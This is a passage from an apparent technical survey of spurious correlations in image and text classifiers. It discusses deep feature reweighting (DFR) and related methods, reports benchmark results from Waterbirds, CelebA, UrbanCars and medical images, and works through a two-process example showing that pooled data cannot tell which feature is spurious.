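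Retraining more of the network on the validation data did not help. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% with one new layer, 87.2% with two, and 77.8% with all layers trained from scratch. DFR also worked when the starting network was poor. With one choice of training settings, an ERM network had a worst-group accuracy of 24.1% on Waterbirds, and DFR raised it to 88.0%.

### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

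The same researchers applied DFR to networks trained on ImageNet, where spurious features occur naturally. The first test used nine broad classes of objects. A ResNet-50 with its last layer fitted to ordinary photographs correctly classified 92% of objects on a black background but only 86% of objects pasted onto random backgrounds.

After the last layer was refitted on images with random backgrounds, 92.4% of predictions stayed the same when only the background changed, up from 87.5%. On images with mismatched backgrounds, the network predicted the background's class 11.2% of the time, down from 14.8%. Adding ordinary photographs to the refitting data kept most of the accuracy on normal images. This experiment needed no group labels, but someone had to cut out the objects, which requires knowing that the background is the problem.

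The second test concerned texture. When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, networks trained on ImageNet tend to follow the texture and people tend to follow the shape. Shape bias is the share of such decisions that follow the shape. To increase it, the researchers used a version of ImageNet in which an image-processing method had replaced the original textures:

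| Network | Last layer or whole network trained on | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Original images | 21.4 | 76.0 |
| DFR | Altered images | 34.0 | 65.1 |
| DFR | Both | 30.6 | 74.5 |
| Whole network trained from scratch | Altered images | 81.4 | 60.3 |
| Whole network trained from scratch | Both | 34.7 | 74.6 |

When retrained on altered images only, DFR gained 12.6 points of shape bias, about a fifth of the gain from training a whole network on them. But it lost 11 points of accuracy on ordinary images. DFR nearly matched full training when both used both kinds of images, but neither had a strong shape bias. Refitting the last layer took minutes on a single graphics processor, so it may still be worth trying first.

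### What later work found

Newer networks soon improved on the 2022 benchmark figures above. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues applied DFR to a more modern image network and reached worst-group accuracies of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA.

They also tested whether specialized training methods learn better features than ERM. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for their ERM network and 90.6% for Group DRO. After DFR, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90.0% for Group DRO. Across six datasets, no specialized method beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had new last layers. Most of Group DRO's advantage therefore comes from how its last layer weights the features.

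Hill and colleagues investigated why retraining helps. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had reported gains even when the held-out data were no better balanced than the training data, so balance seemed to be only part of the explanation. Hill and colleagues first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class move towards the class average. Because the majority groups dominate that average, the original last layer would favour them. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, so gradient descent on them might find the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which can be fairer to small groups.

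Their experiments did not support this. On all four benchmarks, the spread of features within each class did not approach zero relative to the distance between classes, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The new last layer had not reached the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's margin also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

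They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data constant. To make the comparison fair, they trained the ERM network on the held-out examples too. Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did worse than ERM when the held-out set was less balanced. When they left the benchmarks' natural imbalance in place, retraining either made no clear difference or lowered worst-group accuracy. They conclude that better group balance is the main source of the gains, including those of two later methods that use no group labels.

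The results from 2022 are consistent with this explanation. SUBG also trains on balanced data, and it came within four points of DFR on both image datasets. But SUBG needs enough balanced data to train an entire network. On CelebA, it could use 1,387 blond men from the training set, while DFR fitted its last layer with only 182 from the validation set.

On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, so equal groups are not always best. Hill and colleagues also leave open why ERM learns core features when spurious ones predict the label so well, and exactly how a better-balanced set shifts weight from spurious features to core ones.

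### A test with very little data

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, obtained much weaker results from DFR, but under much harder conditions. For four of their five image tasks, they used only 800 training images, with just eight in each rare group. They made one version of each task with two rare groups and one with a single rare group. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent before and after DFR:

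| Task | Spurious feature | Two rare groups | One rare group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 1.8 → 4.8 | 12.0 → 50.0 |
| Smiling | Opacity of a watermark | 7.3 → 34.1 | 1.0 → 1.5 |
| Blond hair | Gender | 38.2 → 35.8 | 40.6 → 41.8 |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 9.2 → 23.0 | 42.1 → 60.5 |

This experiment tested DFR under harsher conditions than the 2022 experiments. The networks were smaller and had no pretraining. The reweighting set had 32 images, all from the training set, because Delzer and Bender wanted every method to work with the same data. They adjusted the existing last layer instead of fitting a new one, and they used no L1 penalty.

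These choices explain much of the difference. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the weights barely changed. The original procedure avoids this problem by starting with a new last layer, but the features of memorized images would still be unrepresentative. Delzer and Bender expect that held-out data would have improved the results. They also suggest that the last layer may be the wrong place to correct very simple features, such as brightness, which a network may separate better in its earlier layers.

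The most successful method in the study, counterfactual knowledge distillation, alters images until the network changes its prediction, then uses a teacher to check whether the correct label has changed too. It raised the average accuracy across groups by about 19 points, compared with about 4 for DFR. It needs no group labels, but the teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, so the method used information that was not available to DFR.

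DFR did much better on the fifth task, classifying the maturity of ovarian follicles, where follicle size was the spurious feature. The reweighting set had 93 images per group, and the network had classified only 81.6% of them correctly before retraining. Worst-group accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of any method on that task.

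## Why does last-layer retraining not contradict the impossibility result?

Training on pooled pairs can produce a network that represents both the invariant and spurious features, but it cannot show which is which. In DFR, a person supplies that information by deciding that, say, the background is spurious, and then building a reweighting set in which the background no longer predicts the label.

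Kirichenko and colleagues state that they assume access to such a set. No published paper appears to compare their result with the theorem directly. Hill and colleagues come closest. They find that the gains from retraining are mainly due to better group balance, but they do not mention the theorem.

### One training set for two tasks

Reversing Waterbirds, so that the label is the background instead of the bird, shows the difference between representing two features and choosing between them. If bird and background match in every training image, each image has the same label in both versions, so the two tasks have the same training data.

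The bird and background tasks differ only on test images where bird and background disagree. Suppose a classifier answers "water" for 30% of the waterbirds on land. It then classifies 30% of these birds and 70% of their backgrounds correctly. Its worst-group accuracies on the two tasks therefore add up to at most 100%, and no training algorithm can be expected to exceed 50% on both. The networks that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on such images reached 38.4% for birds and 36.1% for backgrounds.

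The tests without the misleading part of the image showed that the features were good enough for either task. Worst-group accuracy also rose above 90% on both tasks when the researchers changed the training set so that the background matched the bird in only half of the images. The other half have different labels in the two tasks, so the labels indicate which task the algorithm should learn.

### DFR in the two-process example

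Neither paper contains the following calculation, which applies DFR to the two-process example. Suppose that a network has learned X₁ and X₂ perfectly, and code both features and the label as +1 or −1. In the pooled data, X₁ matches the label 75% of the time, X₂ matches it 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. With unlimited data, ERM therefore gives each feature its log-odds of matching the label as a weight:

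score = ln(0.75/0.25) X₁ + ln(0.85/0.15) X₂ ≈ 1.10 X₁ + 1.73 X₂

The classifier predicts the sign of the score, so it follows X₂ whenever the features disagree.

Now take 10,000 held-out examples from the same pool. To balance them on X₂, we keep all 1,500 examples in which X₂ is wrong and a random 1,500 of the 8,500 in which it is right. To balance them on X₁, we keep all 2,500 examples in which X₁ is wrong and a random 2,500 of the other 7,500. The expected numbers are:

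| Features that match the label | Pooled | Balanced on X₂ | Balanced on X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6,375 | 1,125 | 2,125 |
| Only X₁ | 1,125 | 1,125 | 375 |
| Only X₂ | 2,125 | 375 | 2,125 |
| Neither | 375 | 375 | 375 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |

In the set balanced on X₂, X₂ is right half the time and X₁ is still right 75% of the time. Refitting the last layer on this set gives X₂ a weight of zero and leaves the weight of X₁ unchanged. Balancing on X₁ does the reverse. The next table shows the weights, and the accuracy in a test environment where the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time:

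| Data for the last layer | Weight of X₁ | Weight of X₂ | Accuracy, first process | Accuracy, second process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled (ERM) | 1.10 | 1.73 | 10% | 85% |
| More pooled data | 1.10 | 1.73 | 10% | 85% |
| Balanced on X₂ | 1.10 | 0 | 75% | 10% |
| Balanced on X₁ | 0 | 1.73 | 10% | 85% |

Each row has the same weights for both processes, because both produce the same pool and hence the same balanced subsets. A version of DFR that always balanced on X₂ would fail under the second process, as the theorem implies. DFR succeeds under both processes only if someone chooses to balance on X₂ under the first and X₁ under the second. That choice is one bit of information that the pooled data do not contain.

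With photographs, someone also has to record the chosen attribute for each held-out image or create images in which it varies independently of the class. Kirichenko and colleagues created such images using coloured digits. They grouped the ten digits into five classes and gave each class its own colour. When the colour matched the class in every training image, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 0%. Refitting the last layer on a reweighting set of images with random colours raised it to 77.3%. Nothing in the training images favoured shape over colour, so the preference for shape must have come from the reweighting set.

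A balanced set resembles a second environment. In the example, X₂ matches the label 85% of the time in the pool and 50% in the set balanced on X₂, while X₁ matches it 75% of the time in both. IRM would select X₁ if it received the two sets as environments. But this difference comes from the choice to balance on X₂, and balancing on X₁ would have made X₁ look unstable instead. Real environment labels can correct a mistaken belief about which feature is spurious, but a balanced subset of the pool can't, because it is constructed from that belief.

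A mistake does not show up in worst-group accuracy either. Suppose the second process generated the data and someone wrongly balances on X₂. On new pooled data, with groups defined by the label and X₂, worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 75%, the same score as if the choice had been right. But accuracy in the test environment falls from 85% to 10%.

### How much balance is enough?

The reweighting set does not have to be perfectly balanced. If X₂ matches the label at rate p in that set, its new weight is ln(p/(1 − p)). The classifier switches to X₁ once this weight falls below 1.10, which corresponds to p below 75%. A more accurate core feature makes the switch easier. If X₁ were right 84% of the time, a set in which X₂ is right 83% of the time would be enough.

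This may help explain a result by LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*. They started with group-balanced sets and replaced part of the worst group with other examples of the same class. On CelebA, the full set had 92 people in each group, and the version with 25% of the worst group had 23 blond men and 161 blond women. Across four benchmarks, the first 25% of worst-group data gave on average 67% of the total improvement over ERM. Some of this early improvement came from class balancing, since the classes were balanced at every step.

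### Retraining on data from the target

The missing information can also come from the environment where the classifier will be used. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, studied domain generalization, where a classifier trained on several environments, which they call domains, such as clip art and product photographs, has to work on a new one. They trained a ResNet-50 on the training domains with ERM, froze its features, and refitted the last layer on labelled examples from both the training domains and the new domain. They then tested the classifier on other examples from the new domain.

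Refitting the last layer gave accuracy about 10 to 15 points higher than the best existing methods. This was usually close to the accuracy of a whole network trained on all the domains, though a gap of about five points remained on a few domains. The refit did not work reliably on pretrained features without ERM on the training domains, so the features it needed came partly from that ordinary training.

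In the two-process example, suppose that the target is the test environment, where the spurious feature is right 10% of the time. We can refit the last layer on target data alone, or on an equal mixture of target and pooled data:

| Process | Data for the last layer | Weight of X₁ | Weight of X₂ | Accuracy in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Target | 1.10 | −2.20 | 90% |
| First | Equal mixture | 1.10 | −0.10 | 75% |
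| Second | Target | −2.20 | 1.73 | 90% |
| Second | Equal mixture | −0.30 | 1.73 | 85% |

The weights now differ between the processes because the target data differ. Retraining requires labeled examples from the target, but no one has to identify which feature is spurious.

Training on target data does not necessarily recover the invariant feature. A classifier fitted to the target alone predicts the opposite of the spurious feature, which is the best rule there. The same rule would be right only 10% of the time in an environment where the spurious feature is right 90% of the time. Training on the equal mixture recovers the invariant feature in both processes because the spurious feature happens to match the label close to 50% of the time across the mixture. With other proportions, the classifier would give the spurious feature more weight, either positive or negative.

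Rosenfeld and colleagues call their refit "cheating" because domain generalization assumes no data from the new domain are available. Kirichenko and colleagues present a similar refit as their method, and their benchmarks supply the group labels it needs. So whether last-layer retraining counts as cheating depends on what information the benchmark allows.

### Do a network's own biases settle the choice?

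The theorem is still relevant to neural networks, even though it does not cover learners whose inductive biases suit the data. Networks have inductive biases, but these help only if they favour the invariant feature, and the experiments do not show a consistent preference for it. On Waterbirds, networks relied on the background when the task was to classify birds, and on the bird when the task was to classify backgrounds.

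The L1 penalty in DFR is also a bias, since it favours classifiers that use few features. On the pooled data of the two-process example, increasing the penalty would remove X₁ first because it is the weaker predictor, but X₁ is the wrong feature to remove under the first process. A preference for the feature that best fits the label would make the same mistake there, although it would select the bird on Waterbirds, where the bird matches the label in every image.

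The best evidence for a helpful bias comes from LaBonte and colleagues, who obtained good results without balancing the groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent after they refitted the last layer on held-out data:

| Held-out data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Classes balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
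| Groups balanced | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

The Waterbirds result in the first row is good because the validation set already has equal numbers of each type of bird on land and water. On CelebA and CivilComments, balancing the classes brought most of the improvement, even though it requires no knowledge of the spurious attribute.

Much of this improvement may come from removing the model's bias towards the more common class, rather than from separating the features. In a well-specified logistic regression, changing the class proportions changes the constant term but not the feature weights. Only 15% of the people in CelebA's training set are blond, so the constant term favours "not blond". Balancing the classes removes this advantage, which helps blond men, the worst-performing group. Gender and hair colour remain linked, since men still make up about 6% of the blond people and 48% of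 the others. MultiNLI fits this explanation, because its classes are already balanced and balancing them again made almost no difference. The classes in the two-process example are also equal, so class balancing would not help there.

LaBonte and colleagues also reported what they called a "free lunch". They trained a network on 95% of the data and refitted its last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes in both steps. They used no group labels, even to choose settings. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17 points higher than when they trained a network on all the data with balanced classes, which looks like a gain from pooled data alone.

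Hill and colleagues attribute much of the advantage of last-layer retraining on CelebA and CivilComments to a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes by sampling the rare class more often, which can cause problems when a whole network is trained on these datasets. Refitting only the last layer avoids these problems. With better class balancing, ERM did about as well as retraining in most cases, although a few combinations of methods still beat every version of ERM by more than one standard deviation. Such successes on particular datasets are compatible with the theorem.

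### Does it matter that the fault is in the weights?

Kirichenko and colleagues write that the problem of spurious correlations lies "in the weights assigned to these features" rather than in the features themselves. If so, a theorem about learning invariant features might seem to address the wrong part of the network.

However, choosing weights can amount to choosing features. A last layer that gives X₂ a weight of zero makes the same predictions as a feature extractor that drops X₂, followed by a last layer that uses X₁. The theorem applies to both because it concerns what can be learned from the data, whichever part of the network does the learning. In the two-process example, the features are fixed and only the weights must be chosen, but the pooled data still do not determine which weight should be zero.

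The last-layer weights are not always the only cause of a model's reliance on spurious features. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that, on realistic medical data, DFR can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Could the last layer do without balanced data?

DFR reduces the problem to fitting a linear classifier, and Kirichenko and colleagues hope that studying this simpler problem further will remove the need for balanced data. They suggest using only features that are "robustly predictive across all of the training data".

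In the two-process example, both features meet this description. X₁ is right 75% of the time and X₂ is right 85% of the time, each regardless of whether the other is right. Splitting the pool at random would not distinguish them. Splitting it by date might, but the date is a side variable. A linear problem is easier to compute, but it still lacks the information needed to tell the features apart.

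Rosenfeld and colleagues show one way to use such information. Their method, Domain-Adjusted Regression (DARE), fits a last layer without balanced groups or target data, but it requires a domain label for each training example. It adjusts each domain's frozen features to be uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. It then fits one linear classifier to all the domains, with the constraint that the classifier must not favour any class when applied to a domain's average features. For a new domain, DARE uses the average of the training domains' adjustments.

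Even with domain labels, DARE needs a further assumption. In the underlying model, hidden variables ε produce the features, x = Aε, and the label depends on a weighted sum β·ε plus noise. We can rotate ε and change A and β to compensate, leaving the features and labels unchanged. As Rosenfeld and colleagues note, the same data can therefore come from different values of β. They rule this out by assuming that one component of A is the same in every domain. They also limit how much a new domain may vary in ways that the training domains did not, because no method could learn to handle such variation from the training domains.

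On Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, DARE was about three points more accurate than ERM on the same frozen features in each of the four domains. On VLCS, another benchmark, it was 3.6 points less accurate in one domain. Both differences are much smaller than the 10 to 15 points that Rosenfeld and colleagues gained by refitting the last layer with labelled target data, though the baselines differ.

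## When does reusing a network's features fall short?

Refitting the last layer changes only the weights on the features that the network already computes. Let b describe the bird and g the background, and suppose the network computes the features b + g and b − g. Their sum is 2b, so a linear last layer can still recover the bird. If the network computes only b + g, no choice of weights can separate the bird from the background. DFR therefore needs a network that has kept enough information about the core feature, as well as a balanced set.

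### When does ordinary training learn the core features?

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, derived a condition that depends on how noisy the two kinds of features are. With one feature of each kind, their model is:

- y = x₁ + core noise
- x₂ = y + spurious noise in the training data
- x₂ = spurious noise alone in the data used for refitting

Here x₁ is the core feature and x₂ the spurious one. Write C for the variance of the core noise and S for that of the spurious noise. The best predictor on the training data is αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂, with

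α = S / (C + S)

so the less noisy feature gets the larger share. Suppose that the network has room for only one feature and learns this mixture. Refitting the last layer can then rescale the mixture but can't change its proportions. If x₁ has variance 1, the mean squared errors are:

| Core noise C | Spurious noise S | Share of x₁ in the mixture | Error after refitting | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
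| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.40 |

In the second row, the refitted model has to multiply the mixture by a large number to use x₁, which also magnifies the noise from x₂.

Ye and colleagues prove a more general result for a two-layer linear network with unlimited data. If the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, long training followed by refitting gives at most 1 + C/S times the lowest possible error. If the core noise is larger, they prove a lower bound on the error, which can be far above the optimum. In the standard Waterbirds data, the core noise is smaller, because the bird always matches the label and the background fails to match it in 5% of images.

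To test the opposite case, they flipped labels in the training and refitting data, but not in the test data, so that the bird disagreed with up to 10% of the labels while the background still disagreed with 5%. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent after refitting. They grouped the images by background alone, so the figures are not comparable with other Waterbirds results.

| Labels that disagree with the bird | Features after ERM | Freeze then Train | Pretrained features only |
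|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0 | 94.5 | 93.2 |
| 4% | 92.8 | 92.9 | 92.6 |
| 6% | 90.8 | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| 10% | 87.6 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

Training on Waterbirds made the ImageNet features worse once noise made the bird a less reliable predictor of the label than the background. This change occurred between 4% and 6% noise, close to the threshold predicted by theory.

Freeze then Train, the remedy that Ye and colleagues propose, keeps some features that the labels cannot influence. It takes a pretrained network, finds the directions in which its features vary most across the training images, and freezes them. It then trains a second copy of the network with ERM to supply the remaining features. The method still refits the last layer on data from the target environment, so the core features don't have to be identified in advance. In the linear model, this reduces the error to the optimum for almost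 any noise levels, provided the core signal lies within the frozen directions.

The last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation for the gain on Waterbirds: it came from preserving what the network had learned on ImageNet. At 10% noise, the frozen features alone did slightly better than the full method. On CelebA, the method's advantage over ERM at the same noise level was only 0.7 points.

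### What does pretraining contribute?

Pretraining affects the features much more than the training method does. Izmailov and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights and from ImageNet weights, then applied DFR. They used Waterbirds, CelebA, satellite images grouped by region of the world, and chest X-rays. The X-ray task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the spurious feature is the drain that doctors insert to treat it.

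| Starting weights | Waterbirds | CelebA | Satellite images | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56 | 86 | 28 | 69 |
| ImageNet | 94 | 88 | 44 | 73 |

The first three columns give worst-group accuracy in percent. The X-ray column gives the percent chance that the network ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, for the worse of two groups.

Training the features on Waterbirds made almost no difference for a larger network pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. The network reached 94% after DFR without the feature training and 94.3% with it. Many of the bird species in Waterbirds are classes in that version of ImageNet, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning.

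The satellite images and X-rays look less like ImageNet photographs, and DFR worked less well on them. Its best accuracy on the satellite images, 50.6% in the worst region, was a record in 2022, but it still misclassified about half of that region's images. On the X-rays, DFR often failed to improve the original network. The researchers suggest that the network may already have weighted its features correctly for the X-rays.

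They also compared dozens of networks on each dataset. On Waterbirds and CelebA, a network's average accuracy before refitting predicted its worst-group accuracy after DFR almost perfectly. The relation was somewhat weaker on the satellite images and very weak on the X-rays. Choosing a better network is therefore a good way to improve core features for ordinary photographs, but this may not carry over to medical images.

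### Do earlier layers keep what the last one discards?

A network might compute a core feature in an early layer and lose it before the last one. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore gave the new classifier access to every layer. Their method joins the features of all layers into one long list and fits a linear classifier to it on group-balanced data, with a penalty that favours using few features. It keeps the features with the largest weights and fits a final classifier to those. Worst-group accuracies are in percent, with the standard deviation over five runs:

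| Dataset | DFR | Features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0 ± 0.7 | 88.6 ± 0.5 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 67.3 ± 2.6 | 69.7 ± 1.8 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.9 ± 0.5 |

Only the improvement on CelebA is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Most of the selected features came from late layers, so the last layer had probably lost little that mattered on these datasets. When Hameed and colleagues selected features on unbalanced data, more of them came from early layers, which they attribute to strong spurious features there. Access to more layers also gives the classifier more spurious features to use, so balancing the selection data becomes more important.

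### Does retraining remove the spurious feature?

Any information about the background stays in the frozen features, and refitting can only make the last layer ignore it. To find out whether it does, Le and colleagues applied DFR to Waterbirds and to photographs of skin lesions, where the task is to tell malignant from benign ones. Nearly half of the benign photographs show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. The researchers created the missing group by pasting patches onto malignant images, 60 for validation and 479 for testing. Accuracies are in percent:

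| Group | Before DFR | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Landbird on land | 99.6 | 95.6 |
| Landbird on water | 86.5 | 91.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9 | 92.6 |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5 | 95.1 |

Le and colleagues report that DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8% on the skin images and from 72.9% to 92.6% on Waterbirds. They define the worst group as the one that did worst before retraining. A different group does worst after DFR, so by the usual definition worst-group accuracy after DFR is 77.7% on the skin images and 91.3% on Waterbirds.

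The skin results also raise a doubt about what DFR repaired. The original network was almost equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without a patch. If it had treated patches as a sign of a benign lesion, it should have done much worse on those with a patch. The training set has more than seven times as many benign images as malignant ones, so the network may have just favoured the more common class, and balancing the data would correct that whether or not the network relied on patches.

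After DFR, accuracy was 18 points higher for benign lesions with a patch than for those without, and 13 points higher for malignant ones. This may be because the new last layer learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, since every malignant image with a patch was a composite. If so, the reweighting set itself introduced a spurious feature.

Le and colleagues looked for the cause with activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a neuron or classifier responds to. DFR had set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. Many of the neurons it dropped responded to patches or to the edges of the image, and some it kept responded only to the lesion. But it also kept neurons that responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. In some images, the map for the whole classifier still highlighted the patch,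 though less than the lesion. The researchers show only a few examples and warn that the maps may be inaccurate.

Higher worst-group accuracy therefore means that the classifier makes fewer mistakes in the predefined groups, but it is not evidence that the classifier has cleanly separated the core feature from the spurious one. A more direct test is to change only the spurious feature and count how many predictions change. When Kirichenko and colleagues did this with the backgrounds of ImageNet objects, 7.6% of the retrained classifier's predictions still changed.

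### Can full knowledge of the spurious feature solve this?

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tried to remove background information from the features of pretrained networks. They knew the type of background in every training image and even which pixels belonged to the bird.

The first method scored each neuron by how much it depended on the bird's pixels compared with the background's, and kept only the highest-scoring ones. This improved results with a ResNet-50 but worsened them with DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, whose neurons all mixed bird and background information to a similar degree.

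The second method used a linear transformation to divide the features into three parts. One part had to predict the bird, another had to predict the background, and the third held whatever else was needed to reconstruct the original features. A penalty discouraged any dependence between the first two parts. The researchers learned this transformation on data in which they had repeated the rare groups until all groups were the same size. For the ResNet-50, worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds were:

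| Features given to the linear classifier | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 60.2 |
| The 100 that depend most on the bird | 67.7 |
| The part that predicts the bird | 78.7 |
| The 20 main directions of variation in that part | 81.7 |
| All 2,048, with the classifier fitted to data with balanced backgrounds | 82.9 |

The last row is a form of last-layer retraining, which Darbinyan and colleagues use as an upper bound. Explicitly removing the background almost matched it. Izmailov and colleagues exceeded that bound, reaching 88.2% by applying DFR to a ResNet-50 that had not been trained on Waterbirds. They used a penalty on the weights and Darbinyan and colleagues did not, which probably explains part of the difference.

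The results fit the example of b + g and b − g. The background is spread over many neurons, so deleting neurons works badly, but a linear classifier can still cancel much of it. How much it cancels depends on how the classifier is fitted. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that a standard penalty on squared weights favours features that vary more. A feature that varies five times as much as another needs only a fifth of the weight to have the same effect, so its penalty is 25 times smaller. If the background accounts for much of the variation in the features, the classifier will tend to use it.

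Whitening transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and all directions have the same variance. The original DFR procedure only rescales the features, which leaves them correlated. Adding whitening to DFR improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that whitening assumes the high-variance features are the spurious ones. The theorem behind Freeze then Train instead requires the core features to have high variance, so neither method is a safe default for data whose features nobody has examined.

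### What if there is more than one spurious feature?

A reweighting set balanced on the background contains no information about whether some other feature is spurious. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to study this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image has an urban or rural background and an additional object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other.

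The table shows overall accuracy on data like the training set, and how many points it drops when one or both spurious features are misleading. ERM has three rows because the researchers used the available labels to decide when to stop training.

| Method | Attributes with labels | Overall accuracy | Drop, background misleading | Drop, object misleading | Drop, both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
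| ERM | Background | 97.8 | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| DFR | Background | 97.4 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| ERM | Object | 97.6 | 15.4 | 11.0 | 68.8 |
| DFR | Object | 97.4 | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| ERM | Both | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| DFR | Both | 89.7 | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

Balancing on one attribute reduced the harm from that attribute but increased the harm from the other. Training the whole network on a balanced subset made this effect much stronger. When the subset was balanced using background labels, the drop for a misleading object was 36.4 points.

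This can happen even if the weight of the second spurious feature stays the same. Suppose the network's features for the car, the background and the object match the label in 90%, 95% and 95% of training images, with independent errors. Their log-odds weights are 2.2, 2.9 and 2.9. When the object is misleading but the background matches the label, the two cancel and the prediction depends on the car, so it is right 90% of the time. Balancing on the background reduces the background's weight to zero but leaves the object's weight at 2.9. The misleading object then always outweighs the car, and accuracy on these images falls from 90% to 0%.

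DFR's actual effects were far milder, and it still helped where ERM did worst. With background labels, DFR raised accuracy on images with two misleading features from 29% to 39%. With labels for both attributes, accuracy reached 45%, which is still poor. Li and colleagues appear to have drawn the reweighting set from the training images. Kirichenko and colleagues had found that this works less well than using held-out data.

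Balancing on every spurious attribute requires knowing them all. Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on ImageNet associate watermarks with cardboard cartons, because many carton photographs carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to all test images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to 49%. ImageNet had been in use for more than a decade by then, and anyone who balanced a reweighting set on backgrounds or textures would have left the watermark unbalanced.

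### Can a classifier that fits the training data perfectly be invariant?

Even complete information about the environments may not help if the classifier has too much freedom. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove this for a linear classifier trained on two labelled environments. An input with label y, coded as +1 or −1, is

x = y·c + θ·y·s + noise

where c is the core direction, s is the spurious direction, and θ sets how strongly the spurious feature follows the label. θ differs between the environments, and it may take any value from −1 to 1 at test time. The inputs have many more dimensions than there are training examples.

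According to the theorem, some choices of signal strength and dimension make all of the following true with high probability:

- A classifier that relies almost entirely on c exists, and an algorithm can find it.
- Some classifiers separate all the training examples correctly, with a margin to spare.
- Any algorithm that returns a classifier of this second kind has an error of at least 50% for some value of θ.

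The invariant classifier can fit the training data perfectly, but so can many others, and no algorithm can reliably pick out the invariant one. To classify every example correctly in so many dimensions, a classifier has to draw on individual examples, and drawing on those from the environment with the larger θ makes it use the spurious direction too.

The successful algorithm has two stages. It first fits a separate classifier to each environment, using half of that environment's data. It then uses the other half to choose how to combine the two classifiers, requiring that positive examples get the same average score in both environments. For example, if θ is 1 in the first environment and −0.5 in the second, the two classifiers point roughly along c + s and c − 0.5s. Adding half of the first to all of the second gives 1.5c, which cancels the spurious direction. The second stage chooses only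 two weights, so it cannot memorize the data.

In simulations, IRM and similar methods beat ERM in low dimensions. As the dimension grew, these methods began to fit the training data perfectly and lost their advantage, while the two-stage algorithm kept its accuracy.

DFR has the same two-stage form, and the theorem gives a reason for using held-out data in the second stage. Hameed and colleagues report that balanced data helped only if the network had not already trained on it. But DFR's second stage chooses thousands of weights instead of two and depends on its penalty to limit overfitting.

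## What do methods that use no group labels rely on?

Unlike DFR, several methods need no group labels for their training data. They train a first model and assume that it relies on the spurious feature. If it does, its mistakes show where that feature is misleading, and the methods can give those examples more weight when training a second model.

On Waterbirds, for example, a list of the first model's mistakes contains many waterbirds on land, although nobody has labelled any backgrounds.

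### From mistakes to weights

LfF, a method by Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, trains two networks side by side and makes the first one more biased than ordinary training would. The first network's loss for each example is

(1 − p^q) / q

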